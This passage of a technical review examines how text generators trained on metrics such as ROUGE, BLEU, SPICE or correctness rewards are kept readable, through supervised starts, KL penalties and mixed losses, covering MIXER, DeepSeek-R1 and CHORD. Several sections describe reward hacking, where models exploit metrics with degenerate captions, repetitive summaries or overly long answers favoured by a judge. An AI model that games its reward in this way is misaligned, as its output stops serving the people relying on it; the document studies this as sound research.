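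On this reading, training can fail by aiming at the wrong distribution or by not reaching the right one. If C has 27% of the posterior, the target itself is wrong, and a better optimizer would only match it more closely. Earlier papers on metric training rarely drew this distinction, which clarifies what an anchor can fix. An anchor that acts as a prior can outweigh false evidence but cannot correct it.

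Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the method succeeds because of the KL term, not reward maximization. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the term, while other methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The argument is persuasive about degeneration, but the target still contains the reward, so the quality of the result depends on the reward as much as before.

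Korbak and colleagues also argue that a full distribution is useful in translation and summarization, even though a user who wants one good summary may not mind if the model always writes the same one. They say that it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. The second point counts against a heavily weighted fluency reward, which trains the model to produce that output.

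The Bayesian account offers little help in choosing $\beta$, as its proponents concede. They also say it had yet to explain the observation that, in training from human feedback, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference model. The closed form gives this relation for small departures from the reference model. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under $\rho$, the gain in reward is about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the KL about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At $\beta=0.05$ in the example, the formula gives 0.0122 and the true gain is 0.0124. The approximation does not explain why the pattern would hold throughout a long training run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers leave out the KL penalty, which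 avoids the choice of $\beta$ but returns the objective to reward alone.

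## Training runs with and without a supervised start

A supervised start adds no term to the objective, but early researchers could not train text generators on metrics without one. Ranzato and colleagues tried REINFORCE on randomly initialized models for headline writing, translation and image captioning, but it never converged in a reasonable time. On the headline task, a random model almost never earns a reward to learn from. The reward was ROUGE-2, which is zero unless the output shares a pair of consecutive words with the human headline. The vocabulary had 6,828 words and the average headline about ten, so a headline of random words has roughly a one in 600,000 chance of earning any reward. With 179,414 training headlines and one sample for each, the model would earn a reward about once in every three passes through the data.

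Likelihood training makes rewards far more common. Ranzato and colleagues note that it lowers perplexity from about 10,000 to about 50, which cuts the effective number of possible ten-word texts from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$. That is still far too many to search, but a trained model's samples cluster around sensible headlines, many of which share words with the reference.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues developed Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (MIXER), which switches each text from likelihood training to reinforcement learning a few words at a time, starting from the end of the text.

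1. The model trains on likelihood alone for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 25 for translation.
2. For the next five epochs, the likelihood loss covers all but the last two words of each text (three in translation). The model reads the human's words up to that point and samples the rest itself. The metric scores the result, and REINFORCE updates the sampled words.
3. The boundary moves back by another two or three words, and training continues for five more epochs.
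4. Step 3 repeats until the model writes the whole text and REINFORCE is the only loss.

With headlines capped at 15 words, reinforcement learning reaches the first word in the eighth stage, so the reinforcement learning stages take about 40 epochs, twice as long as the likelihood stage. In the early stages the model can make few mistakes, because it only adds the last few words to a text written by a person.

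The experiments compared MIXER with ordinary likelihood training and two other methods that train one word at a time. One is the earlier remedy that sometimes feeds the model its own last word. The other feeds it a weighted blend of its most probable words. These are the test scores with greedy decoding:

| Task and metric | Likelihood | Own words as input | Blended words as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
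| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on every task, but the reward did not always produce most of the gain. In translation, feeding the model its own words during training raised BLEU by 2.38 points without any reward, about 80% of MIXER's gain of 2.99. In headline writing, the same change lowered the score, so MIXER's improvement there probably came from training on the metric. On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other models with beam search, which is several times slower.

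Ranzato and colleagues say the gradual schedule was important on all three tasks, but they report no run that went straight from the supervised start to pure REINFORCE. The final stage has no likelihood term, so only the starting point and the decision when to stop keep the model near human text. The researchers chose the final model by its BLEU or ROUGE score on held-out data, which would not reveal that the writing had become worse, and they collected no human ratings.

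The paper's sample headlines look readable. The worst repetition, such as "outbreak outbreak outbreak", came from methods trained without a reward. But one MIXER headline begins "greece does not take radical measures", when the article said that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take them. Ten-word headlines also leave little room for the gradual breakdown that Paulus and colleagues later saw in full summaries.

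### Trouble with the schedule

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, reimplemented MIXER and reproduced its BLEU score on captions. When they used MIXER to optimize a weighted sum of four standard caption metrics, they found it very sensitive to the schedule for moving the boundary and to settings such as the learning rate. With the original optimization algorithm, MIXER reached a CIDEr score of 92.4, below the likelihood-trained model's 94.7. A different algorithm and ten attempts with different settings raised MIXER's score to 99.1. Their own method reached 101.3, and repeated runs gave similar results.

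The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIXER, because the runs Liu and colleagues plotted had only one intermediate stage, which used likelihood for the first six words and REINFORCE for the rest. Still, a method that needs ten attempts is hard to rely on, especially when each attempt is a long training run.

Liu and colleagues traced the trouble to how MIXER assigns credit. It gives every sampled word the score of the entire caption, so a good word in a bad caption loses probability. Their method estimates a separate value for each word by sampling several ways of finishing the caption after it and averaging their scores. This let them drop the likelihood loss after the supervised start.

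Their runs therefore test a supervised start with no later anchor, and the result depended on the reward. SPICE, a caption metric, parses sentences and compares the objects and relationships they mention with those in human captions. When Liu and colleagues trained on SPICE alone, the model described a photo of a fire truck with phrases such as "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". SPICE largely ignores grammar, and the supervised start was not enough to keep the captions readable. The ROUGE-only summarizer of Paulus and colleagues also became hard to read despite a supervised start.

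Liu and colleagues solved the problem by changing the reward to an equally weighted combination of SPICE and CIDEr, which they call SPIDEr. Human raters judged significantly more captions acceptable from the resulting model than from the likelihood-trained one. The rating scale mostly measured whether a caption described the image correctly, so this is better evidence about accuracy than about readability. The result does show that a supervised start can be enough when the reward is hard to exploit.

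### How much the reward adds

Policy gradient can reinforce only what the model samples, and a trained model mostly samples outputs to which it already assigns high probability. The supervised start might therefore account for nearly everything the final model can do. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with simulations and real translation models in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*.

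The simulated model chose a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation system. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the other words among the ten most probable earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. This was easier than real training because the reward had no noise and the learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one. Within 100,000 steps, the correct word became the most probable only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, which is roughly the length of a real training run.

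In a real German-to-English system, training on BLEU raised the score from 30.31 to 30.73. The model ranked more correct words first and fewer second, with little consistent change at lower ranks. This matches the simulation, and it means that such training can't fix many of the errors, because when the supervised model did not rank the correct word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time.

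Choshen and colleagues then replaced BLEU with a constant reward of 1 for every output. The score rose to 30.72, almost exactly the same gain as with BLEU. A constant reward carries no information about quality, so the gain must have come from something else.

Choshen and colleagues' explanation is that policy gradient makes a model more confident in its existing choices, whatever the reward. They call this the peakiness effect. Suppose the most probable next word has probability 0.9 and every sample earns a reward of 1. Nine times in ten, the model samples that word, and the update raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.1. One time in ten, it samples another word, and the update lowers the top word's score by an amount proportional to 0.9. The changes cancel on average, since $0.9\times0.1=0.1\times0.9$, but most individual steps favor the top word. Earlier work had found that concentrating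 a model's probabilities on its top choices can improve its scores, so BLEU might rise even if the model learned nothing about translation.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the conclusion depends on where the model starts. They ran reinforcement learning on translated TED talks, starting from two supervised models. One had already trained on the same talks, and the other on a larger collection from a different domain. The table gives BLEU scores with beam search.

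| Training after the supervised start | Start from the same talks | Start from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the talks | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training samples several outputs for each input and shifts probability among them according to their scores. Choshen and colleagues had proved that the common form of this method does not maximize the expected reward, but it gave the best results of any reward-based method here.

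When the model had already been trained on the talks, reinforcement learning added at most about half a point. When the material was new to the model, the BLEU reward added several points and a constant reward added none. The constant reward increased this second model's confidence more than real rewards did, but the average probability of the correct word fell by 0.12, whereas it rose by 0.10 with a plain BLEU reward. This is good evidence that the peakiness effect cannot explain the gains on new material.

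Choshen and colleagues found almost no gain from reinforcement learning on data from the collection that had already trained their model, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer found the same in that situation. The two papers disagree about whether policy gradient can promote words that start at low ranks. Kiegeland and Kreutzer got more correct words out of the lowest ranks by sampling more adventurously. In the new domain, however, cautious sampling, which kept the model closer to what it already knew, gave a BLEU of 23.82, compared with 21.58 for adventurous sampling.

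Both papers also support the view that the supervised start is important. Kiegeland and Kreutzer state that all their methods would fail if trained from scratch. Even in the new domain, their best reward-based method gained only 6.7 points, compared with 9 from likelihood training on human translations. However, they wanted to know whether scores alone could improve a model when no human translations are available, not to beat likelihood training.

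Neither paper measured readability. Even if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens choices that the supervised model already favored, the output may not stay as fluent as before. Training on SPICE, for example, strung phrases such as "on the street" and "with a bus" into nonsense, although such phrases are presumably common in the output of any captioning model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

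Developers pretrain large language models by likelihood on enormous collections of text, then traditionally fine-tune them on examples of good answers before any reinforcement learning. Leaving out the supervised start now means skipping only the fine-tuning, and a model trained this way has still learned to write from human text.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained two models from the same pretrained model: DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning and DeepSeek-R1 with it. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

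The reasoning it wrote before those answers was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. No part of the reward favored readable reasoning, and the KL penalty held the model only weakly to its starting point. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. As in the idealized case of repeated rounds, such a penalty slows the drift from the starting point but does not limit how far the model can drift.

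For R1, Guo and colleagues restored a supervised stage, using R1-Zero's solutions rewritten in a more human style. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), R1-Zero solved thousands of problems, and the researchers kept the solutions that had correct answers and a readable format. Filters removed repetitive text and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, another language model rewrote the rest using their versions as a guide, and people checked the results.

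Training then alternated between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. The table shows how the scores changed at each stage.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after first supervised stage | After first reinforcement stage | After second supervised stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
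| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the first supervised stage, R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. Later training recovered the loss on the AIME, but the final R1 still scored more than nine points below R1-Zero on the CNMO, a Chinese competition. This fits the researchers' view that supervised training can limit exploration, because human solutions often leave out steps such as checking one's own work.

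These benchmarks do not measure readability, so the evidence that R1 is easier to read comes mostly from its developers' description. We also cannot attribute any improvement to the supervised start alone, because the developers added a reward for keeping to one language in the first reinforcement learning stage.

The model also needed further work to stay readable. After the first reinforcement stage, its output was still sometimes chaotic, so the developers removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before using the rest in the second supervised stage. That stage used about 800,000 examples, compared with thousands in the first. In the final reinforcement stage, they made sampling less random because more random sampling produced incoherent text. They also limited a learned reward for user preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer training on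 it could lead the model to exploit it.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes the R1-Zero approach as a great success on tasks with checkable answers and extends it to open-ended tasks, where keeping training stable required additional strategies. Open-ended tasks are closer to the summarization and captioning in earlier work, because no simple rule can determine whether the text is good.

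### What the supervised data fixes in advance

A controlled experiment shows more directly how reinforcement learning depends on its starting point. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small language model artificial arithmetic with two types of problem. In evaluation problems, the model must find the result of several operations on a given starting value, and in inversion problems it must find the starting value from the result. Working forward through the operations or backward from the end can solve either type, but working forward is easier for evaluation and working backward is easier for inversion.

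They gave three models a supervised start on problems with two to five steps. One trained on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of both. They then trained all three by reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding correct answers. The table shows accuracy on new problems of that length.

| Solutions in the supervised data | Before reinforcement learning | After, all problems | After, evaluation | After, inversion |
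|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The mixed model began ten points behind the forward-only model and finished 37 points ahead. At first it picked a method at random for each problem, but within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning it learned to match the method to the problem. The models that started with only one method never learned the other. On inversion problems, the forward-only model went from 10.7% to 11.0%, although its reward would have risen sharply if it had begun working backward.

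Reinforcement learning could still improve a method the model already had. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems, but only when it trained on problems harder than those in the supervised data. In another test, the model had to solve a chain of problems, passing each answer to the next. It learned to handle longer chains if the supervised data included chains of two problems, but did not improve at all if the data included none.

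These results resemble Choshen and colleagues' finding that policy gradient seldom promotes a word that starts far down the ranking, though this experiment looked at whole ways of solving a problem, not single words. The results come from a small model on an artificial task, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that in other work, prolonged training on difficult problems appears to produce new abilities. The experiment also did not test readability, because the reward measured correctness and the supervised solutions followed fixed templates.

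The same account would still explain the language mixing in R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing may have come from the model's pretraining data, which were mostly Chinese and English. The pretrained model could therefore already write in both languages, and a reward for correct answers did not discourage mixing them.

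## Tuning the mixing weight against automatic scores

Unlike a supervised start, a mixed loss keeps pulling the model toward the training texts throughout reinforcement learning. The strength of the pull depends on the ratio of the RL weight to the likelihood weight, which developers set by trial and error.

### Running a mixed loss

A typical run has five steps.

1. The developers train the model by likelihood alone until it stops improving on validation data, a set of examples that the model does not train on.
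2. For each batch of inputs, they compute the likelihood loss on the human texts.
3. The model also writes its own outputs for the same inputs. The metric scores them, and the scores give the policy gradient loss.
4. The developers multiply each loss by its weight, add the two, and update the model once to reduce the sum.
5. They stop when the validation score stops rising, repeat the run with other weights, and keep the weight with the best validation score.

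After step 1 the model already fits the human texts about as well as it can, so the likelihood loss changes it little at first. The loss has a strong effect only once the reward has moved the model away from those texts.

### A sweep on three translation tasks

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained Transformers on about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 24 million for Chinese and English in both directions. They gave the likelihood loss a weight of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and the reinforcement learning (RL) loss the remainder. A weight of 0 is RL alone, and the other five correspond to RL-to-likelihood ratios of 9, 2.3, 1, 0.43 and 0.11.

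A likelihood weight of 0.3 gave the best results. The table shows BLEU on the test data, averaged over at least five runs.

| Training after the supervised start | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Mixed loss, ratio 2.3 | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Reinforcement learning alone added 0.21 to 0.43 points, and the likelihood loss added another 0.16 to 0.32. Choshen and colleagues gained 0.41 points with a constant reward, so the gain from reinforcement learning alone may owe little to the information in BLEU. The gain from the likelihood loss is more persuasive because it appeared on all three tasks, but it is small.

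Adding training data raised BLEU much more than the mixed loss did. For Chinese to English, Wu and colleagues added millions of sentences that existed in only one of the languages and used machine translation to supply the other side. Likelihood training on this larger collection reached a BLEU of 26.13, a gain of 1.84 points, compared with 0.75 from the mixed loss on the original data. Using the mixed loss on the larger collection then raised the score to 26.73. They kept the likelihood weight at 0.3 in these runs without retuning it.

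One of these experiments resembles training with a KL penalty. For Chinese sentences without a human translation, the supervised model's best translation served as the reference in both losses. The likelihood loss therefore held the model near its earlier output instead of near human writing. The mixed loss on these sentences gave a BLEU of 25.22, slightly above the 25.04 obtained with human translations. All of these comparisons use BLEU, which was also the reward, and do not measure how readable the translations are.

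### Why the published weights are not comparable

Other developers settled on very different ratios.

| System | Likelihood weight | RL weight | RL-to-likelihood ratio | Reward | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (translation) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | BLEU × reference length | None |
| Google's 2016 translation system | 0.017 | 1 | 59 | A sentence-level relative of BLEU | Average of several samples |
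| Paulus and colleagues (summarization) | 0.0016 | 0.9984 | 624 | ROUGE-L | Greedy output |

The ratio of reward weight to likelihood weight was about 270 times higher in Paulus and colleagues' work than in Wu and colleagues', but the two ratios are in different units because Wu and colleagues multiplied each BLEU score by the number of words in the reference translation. For a 25-word reference, a ratio of 2.3 on the multiplied score equals a ratio of 58 on plain BLEU, almost exactly the ratio in Google's system.

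The size of the reward differences matters too. Because policy gradient multiplies each word's update by the reward minus the baseline, $r-b$, the reward pushes a sampled word $\omega(r-b)$ times as hard as the likelihood loss pushes a human-written one, where $\omega$ is the RL-to-likelihood ratio. Suppose that a sampled output scores 0.05 above the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective weights are then

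$$\underbrace{624\times0.05\approx31}_{\text{Paulus}},\qquad \underbrace{59\times0.05\approx2.9}_{\text{Google}},\qquad \underbrace{2.3\times25\times0.05\approx2.9}_{\text{Wu}}.$$

The gap between the first system and the last falls from 270 to about 11, and even that figure depends on samples differing by the same amount in translation and summarization. The length multiplier also makes the effective weight vary within a dataset. A 50-word sentence gets twice the weight of a 25-word one, so the likelihood loss is relatively weakest on the longest sentences.

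The calculation for Wu and colleagues describes only the average push, because their mixed runs had no baseline. If a sampled translation has a BLEU of 0.30 and the reference has 25 words, the reward is 7.5, and the update pushes the first sampled word 17.5 times as hard as the likelihood loss pushes a human one. Later words get less, because each word receives credit only for the score earned from that point on. Most of this push cancels out over many samples, since subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, but the push adds noise to every step. Wu and colleagues found that a learned baseline changed BLEU by no more than 0.04 points, and suggested that their models were so confident that the samples varied little.

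The two losses can also produce updates of very different sizes before any weighting. A human-written word that the model finds unlikely produces a large likelihood update, whereas the model mostly samples words it already finds likely. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, compared the gradients of the two losses in a language model learning mathematics. The average gradient from likelihood training on another model's solutions was about 30 times as large as the gradient from reinforcement learning in the first 25 steps, and 13 to 17 times as large over the next 175. With equal weights, the likelihood loss would therefore dominate training in that setting.

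### Copied and retuned weights in summarization

Some later researchers reused Paulus and colleagues' weight unchanged. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, kept the likelihood loss because training on ROUGE alone might cause too much repetition. They used the same ratio of 624 on CNN/DailyMail, the collection of news articles Paulus and colleagues had used, and then on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. They trained two sizes of BART, a network pretrained on a large amount of text. The table shows how the scores changed from likelihood training to the mixed loss with a ROUGE reward. BERTScore compares texts by the meaning of their words, as a language model represents it.

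| Model and dataset | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, CNN/DailyMail | +2.85 | +1.59 | +1.38 |
| Small model, WikiHow | +1.88 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Large model, CNN/DailyMail | +0.69 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Large model, WikiHow | +0.42 | +0.16 | +0.02 |

ROUGE-L rose in every case, but the other two scores rose clearly in only one, and both fell with the large model on CNN/DailyMail. The same weight therefore gave a general improvement in one setting and something closer to metric exploitation in another.

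Fu and colleagues also trained with a reward that was a weighted sum of four measures, and they updated the weights during training. The mixing weight stayed fixed, so any change in the size of the reward also changed the effective strength of the likelihood loss. Human judges preferred the summaries from this reward to those from the ROUGE reward in 56% of comparisons. They were asked which summary was more similar to the human one, not which read better.

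In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) instead tuned the weight separately for each of nine summarization datasets. They tried likelihood weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared ROUGE on validation data. These are some of their ROUGE-1 scores with all the training data.

| Dataset | Ratio 9 | Ratio 2.3 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.43 | Ratio 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 3.50 | 15.37 | 24.36 | 29.17 | 35.56 |
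| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 23.04 | 34.02 | 35.56 | 38.84 | 41.60 |
| Gigaword (headlines) | 28.48 | 39.89 | 41.61 | 43.67 | 42.68 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 1.04 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 6.34 | 10.98 |

They chose a likelihood weight of 0.9 for eight of the nine datasets and 0.7 for Gigaword. On CNN/DailyMail, their ratio of reward weight to likelihood weight was therefore 0.11, while Paulus and colleagues used a ratio more than 5,000 times larger. At a ratio of 9, ROUGE-1 was below 7 on five datasets, so the models had clearly broken down.

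These runs used plain REINFORCE with one article per batch, which makes the updates very noisy, and this noise may explain much of the breakdown. When Parnell and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples for 2,000 steps, the weight hardly mattered on CNN/DailyMail, where ROUGE-1 stayed between 39.5 and 41.0. On most datasets the best weight was the highest they tried, so the optimum may be higher, or even likelihood training alone.

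They then used these weights with two other reinforcement learning losses, assuming that a weight tuned for REINFORCE would suit similar losses. On the CNN/DailyMail test data, ROUGE-L, the reward, rose from 37.94 to between 38.19 and 38.28, while ROUGE-2 fell from 18.15 to between 17.74 and 17.91.

### What a score cannot reveal about its own exploitation

Choosing the weight by BLEU or ROUGE relies on the same score that the model may be exploiting. In the earlier example with two readable summaries and one string of gibberish, the mixed loss gives an average score of 0.43 at a ratio of 14, 0.46 at 28 and 0.50 at 1,000. A developer tuning by score would pick 1,000, where 98.6% of the output is gibberish.

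Something similar could have happened with real summaries. Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only model scored higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L than their mixed model, so tuning the mixing weight on either metric would have removed the likelihood loss.

In the sweeps by Wu, Parnell and their colleagues, the smallest weight on the likelihood loss did not give the best scores. If training succeeded completely, adding a likelihood loss could only lower the expected reward. The peak at a ratio of 2.3 in the translation sweep therefore shows that training fell short of the optimum and that the likelihood loss either helped it get closer or helped the model handle new sentences. Wu and colleagues similarly interpret the peak as a sign that the likelihood loss stabilizes training.

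This benefit is different from readability, and the two may require different weights. A score-based sweep can catch a breakdown that lowers the score, such as the one in the summarization runs, but a fault that raises the score looks like an improvement. To detect that kind of fault, developers need a measure that is not part of the reward. Fu and colleagues used BERTScore as such a measure, but not to choose the weight.

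### The mixed loss returns in training for reasoning

Mixed losses have become popular again for training language models to solve problems with checkable answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys about a dozen ways of combining the two and reports that such combinations became more common in research between 2023 and 2025.

The likelihood loss is now used for a different purpose, which is to teach the model to solve problems that it cannot solve by trial and error. Its target texts are usually worked solutions, called demonstrations, that a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1 has written. The loss therefore keeps the model's writing close to the stronger model's, and only indirectly close to human text.

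Adding the reinforcement learning and likelihood losses with a fixed weight has not worked well. Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. It reached 45.5% with reinforcement learning alone, 44.1% with likelihood training alone, and only 40.1% with a plain mixture of the two. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried fixed likelihood weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, which are reinforcement-to-likelihood ratios of 1, 9 and 49. The smallest weight did the least harm, but did not significantly improve on reinforcement learning alone.

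These results probably differ from the 2018 translation results because the training texts differ. Wu and colleagues computed the likelihood loss on the same kind of text they had used for the supervised start, so it mostly corrected drift. Demonstrations from a different model are unfamiliar to the generator from the first step, so they produce very large updates.

Two other results from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the reward rose steadily for a model without previous fine-tuning, which had no established style to disrupt. When they taught a small model to use software tools with a declining likelihood weight, demonstrations from a model weaker than DeepSeek-R1 but closer in style to the small model gave higher accuracy than DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations (78.1% against 77.6%).

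### Weights that change during training

Several recent methods therefore vary the weight. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) starts from a mixed loss, an objective that subtracts a forward KL from the expected reward, and proposes Hybrid Post-Training. For each question, the model writes eight answers and a program checks them. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the question contributes only a likelihood loss on its demonstration. Otherwise, it contributes only a reinforcement learning loss.

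In the main runs the threshold was zero, so the model learned from a demonstration only when all eight answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning produces no update in that case, because the baseline is the average score of the eight answers and every answer's score equals it. The share of demonstrations in training began high, fell as the model improved, and settled at a low level above zero.

Hybrid Post-Training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the six benchmarks to 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for likelihood training followed by reinforcement learning. On a smaller model, raising the threshold so that training used the demonstrations more lowered accuracy from 41.9% at a threshold of zero to 38.7% at one correct answer in eight and 39.0% at two in eight. Lv and colleagues measured accuracy and the variety and length of the model's answers, but not whether people found the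 answers readable.

CHORD, from Zhang and colleagues, has two versions. The first lowers the likelihood weight on a fixed schedule, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, which raises the RL-to-likelihood ratio from 0.11 to 19. The second keeps the weight at 0.1 but multiplies the loss on each word by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. The factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, which makes the ratio 36, and about 0.01 at $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$, which makes it about 900. An ordinary likelihood loss disrupts the model because it pushes hardest on words the model finds very unlikely.

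The table compares the methods on AMC, an American mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Length is the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) in answers to mathematics problems.

| Training | AMC accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 24.7 | 659 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
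| Likelihood, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| CHORD with a declining weight | 60.8 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| CHORD with word-by-word weights | 62.5 | 56.2 | 2,444 |
| Demonstrations by DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 6,132 |

With a declining weight, the model's answers became almost exactly as long as the demonstrations. In the sample answers that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model also picked up habits from the demonstrations, such as thinking aloud, commenting on its own reasoning and going back over earlier steps. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote short answers that followed a fixed template, and the word-by-word version kept a clear structure while adding some checks.

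The likelihood loss trained the model to copy the style of its target texts, which in this case probably made the answers harder to read. But the researchers collected no ratings from readers, and a few chosen examples are weak evidence.

They also set the weight automatically from the reward. On the tool-use task, the likelihood weight was a threshold minus the model's average reward, or zero if the average was above the threshold. Accuracy was 78.1% with a threshold of 0.5 and 75.6% with 0.7, compared with 77.1% for reinforcement learning alone. The developer then has to tune a threshold instead of a weight, again by score.

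CHORD's test on medical questions is its closest counterpart to early metric training. A language model judged the answers because no program could check them. The declining weight raised the score from 76.8 for reinforcement learning alone to 80.6, but answers grew from 685 tokens to 1,395. The word-by-word weights raised the score to 81.3, with answers of 1,128 tokens. The demonstrations averaged 550 tokens, so imitation alone cannot explain answers twice that long, and the judge may simply have scored longer answers higher.

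### Prefix-RFT

Huang and colleagues' method, Prefix-RFT, avoids a separate likelihood loss. The model writes seven answers to a problem in the usual way. For the eighth, it receives the opening of a demonstration and writes the rest. Reinforcement learning then uses all eight answers, so the demonstration's words gain probability only if the finished answer scores above the average of the eight.

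The opening part covers up to 95% of the demonstration at first and tends to get shorter during training. MIXER also had the model finish human-written texts from earlier and earlier points, but it applied the likelihood loss to the human part regardless of how well the finished text scored.

Huang and colleagues also train on only the 20% of demonstration words about which the model is least certain. Their full method reached an average accuracy of 51.8%. Training on all the demonstration words gave 45.7%, about the same as reinforcement learning alone, and the answers became excessively long. Replacing the score-based weights with a fixed weight of 0.001 on the demonstration words gave 43.8%.

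Hybrid Post-Training and Prefix-RFT used the same model and the same six benchmarks, so their average accuracies can be compared. LUFFY, a competing method, places whole demonstrations among the model's own answers.

| Training | Reported by Lv and colleagues (%) | Reported by Huang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 44.5 | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 43.1 | 45.5 |
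| Likelihood, then reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 48.2 |
| Mixed loss with a fixed weight | – | 40.1 |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| The researchers' own method | 52.7 | 51.8 |

The two new methods differ by 0.9 points, less than the 2.4-point gap between the two results for reinforcement learning alone, so the figures do not show which is better. Both clearly beat a fixed weight and the usual two-stage training.

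Prefix-RFT also needs few demonstrations. On a smaller model, cutting them from about 45,000 to 450 lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 37.6%, still well above the 30.0% from reinforcement learning alone. Like Lv and colleagues, Huang and colleagues tracked accuracy and answer length but not readability. They tested only mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions and left open-ended writing and unreliable rewards to future work.

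## Human ratings of readability

A metric that a model is trained to raise cannot show whether the text still reads well, so people have to read it. Because this takes time and money, researchers have mostly asked people to rate text from a few finished models, not from every weight setting they tried.

### Three summarizers and 100 articles

Paulus and colleagues compared three versions of one summarization network. The first was trained on likelihood alone. The other two started from its parameters and continued training with reinforcement learning, one using only the ROUGE-L reward and the other using a mixed loss that weighted the reinforcement learning term 624 times as heavily as the likelihood term.

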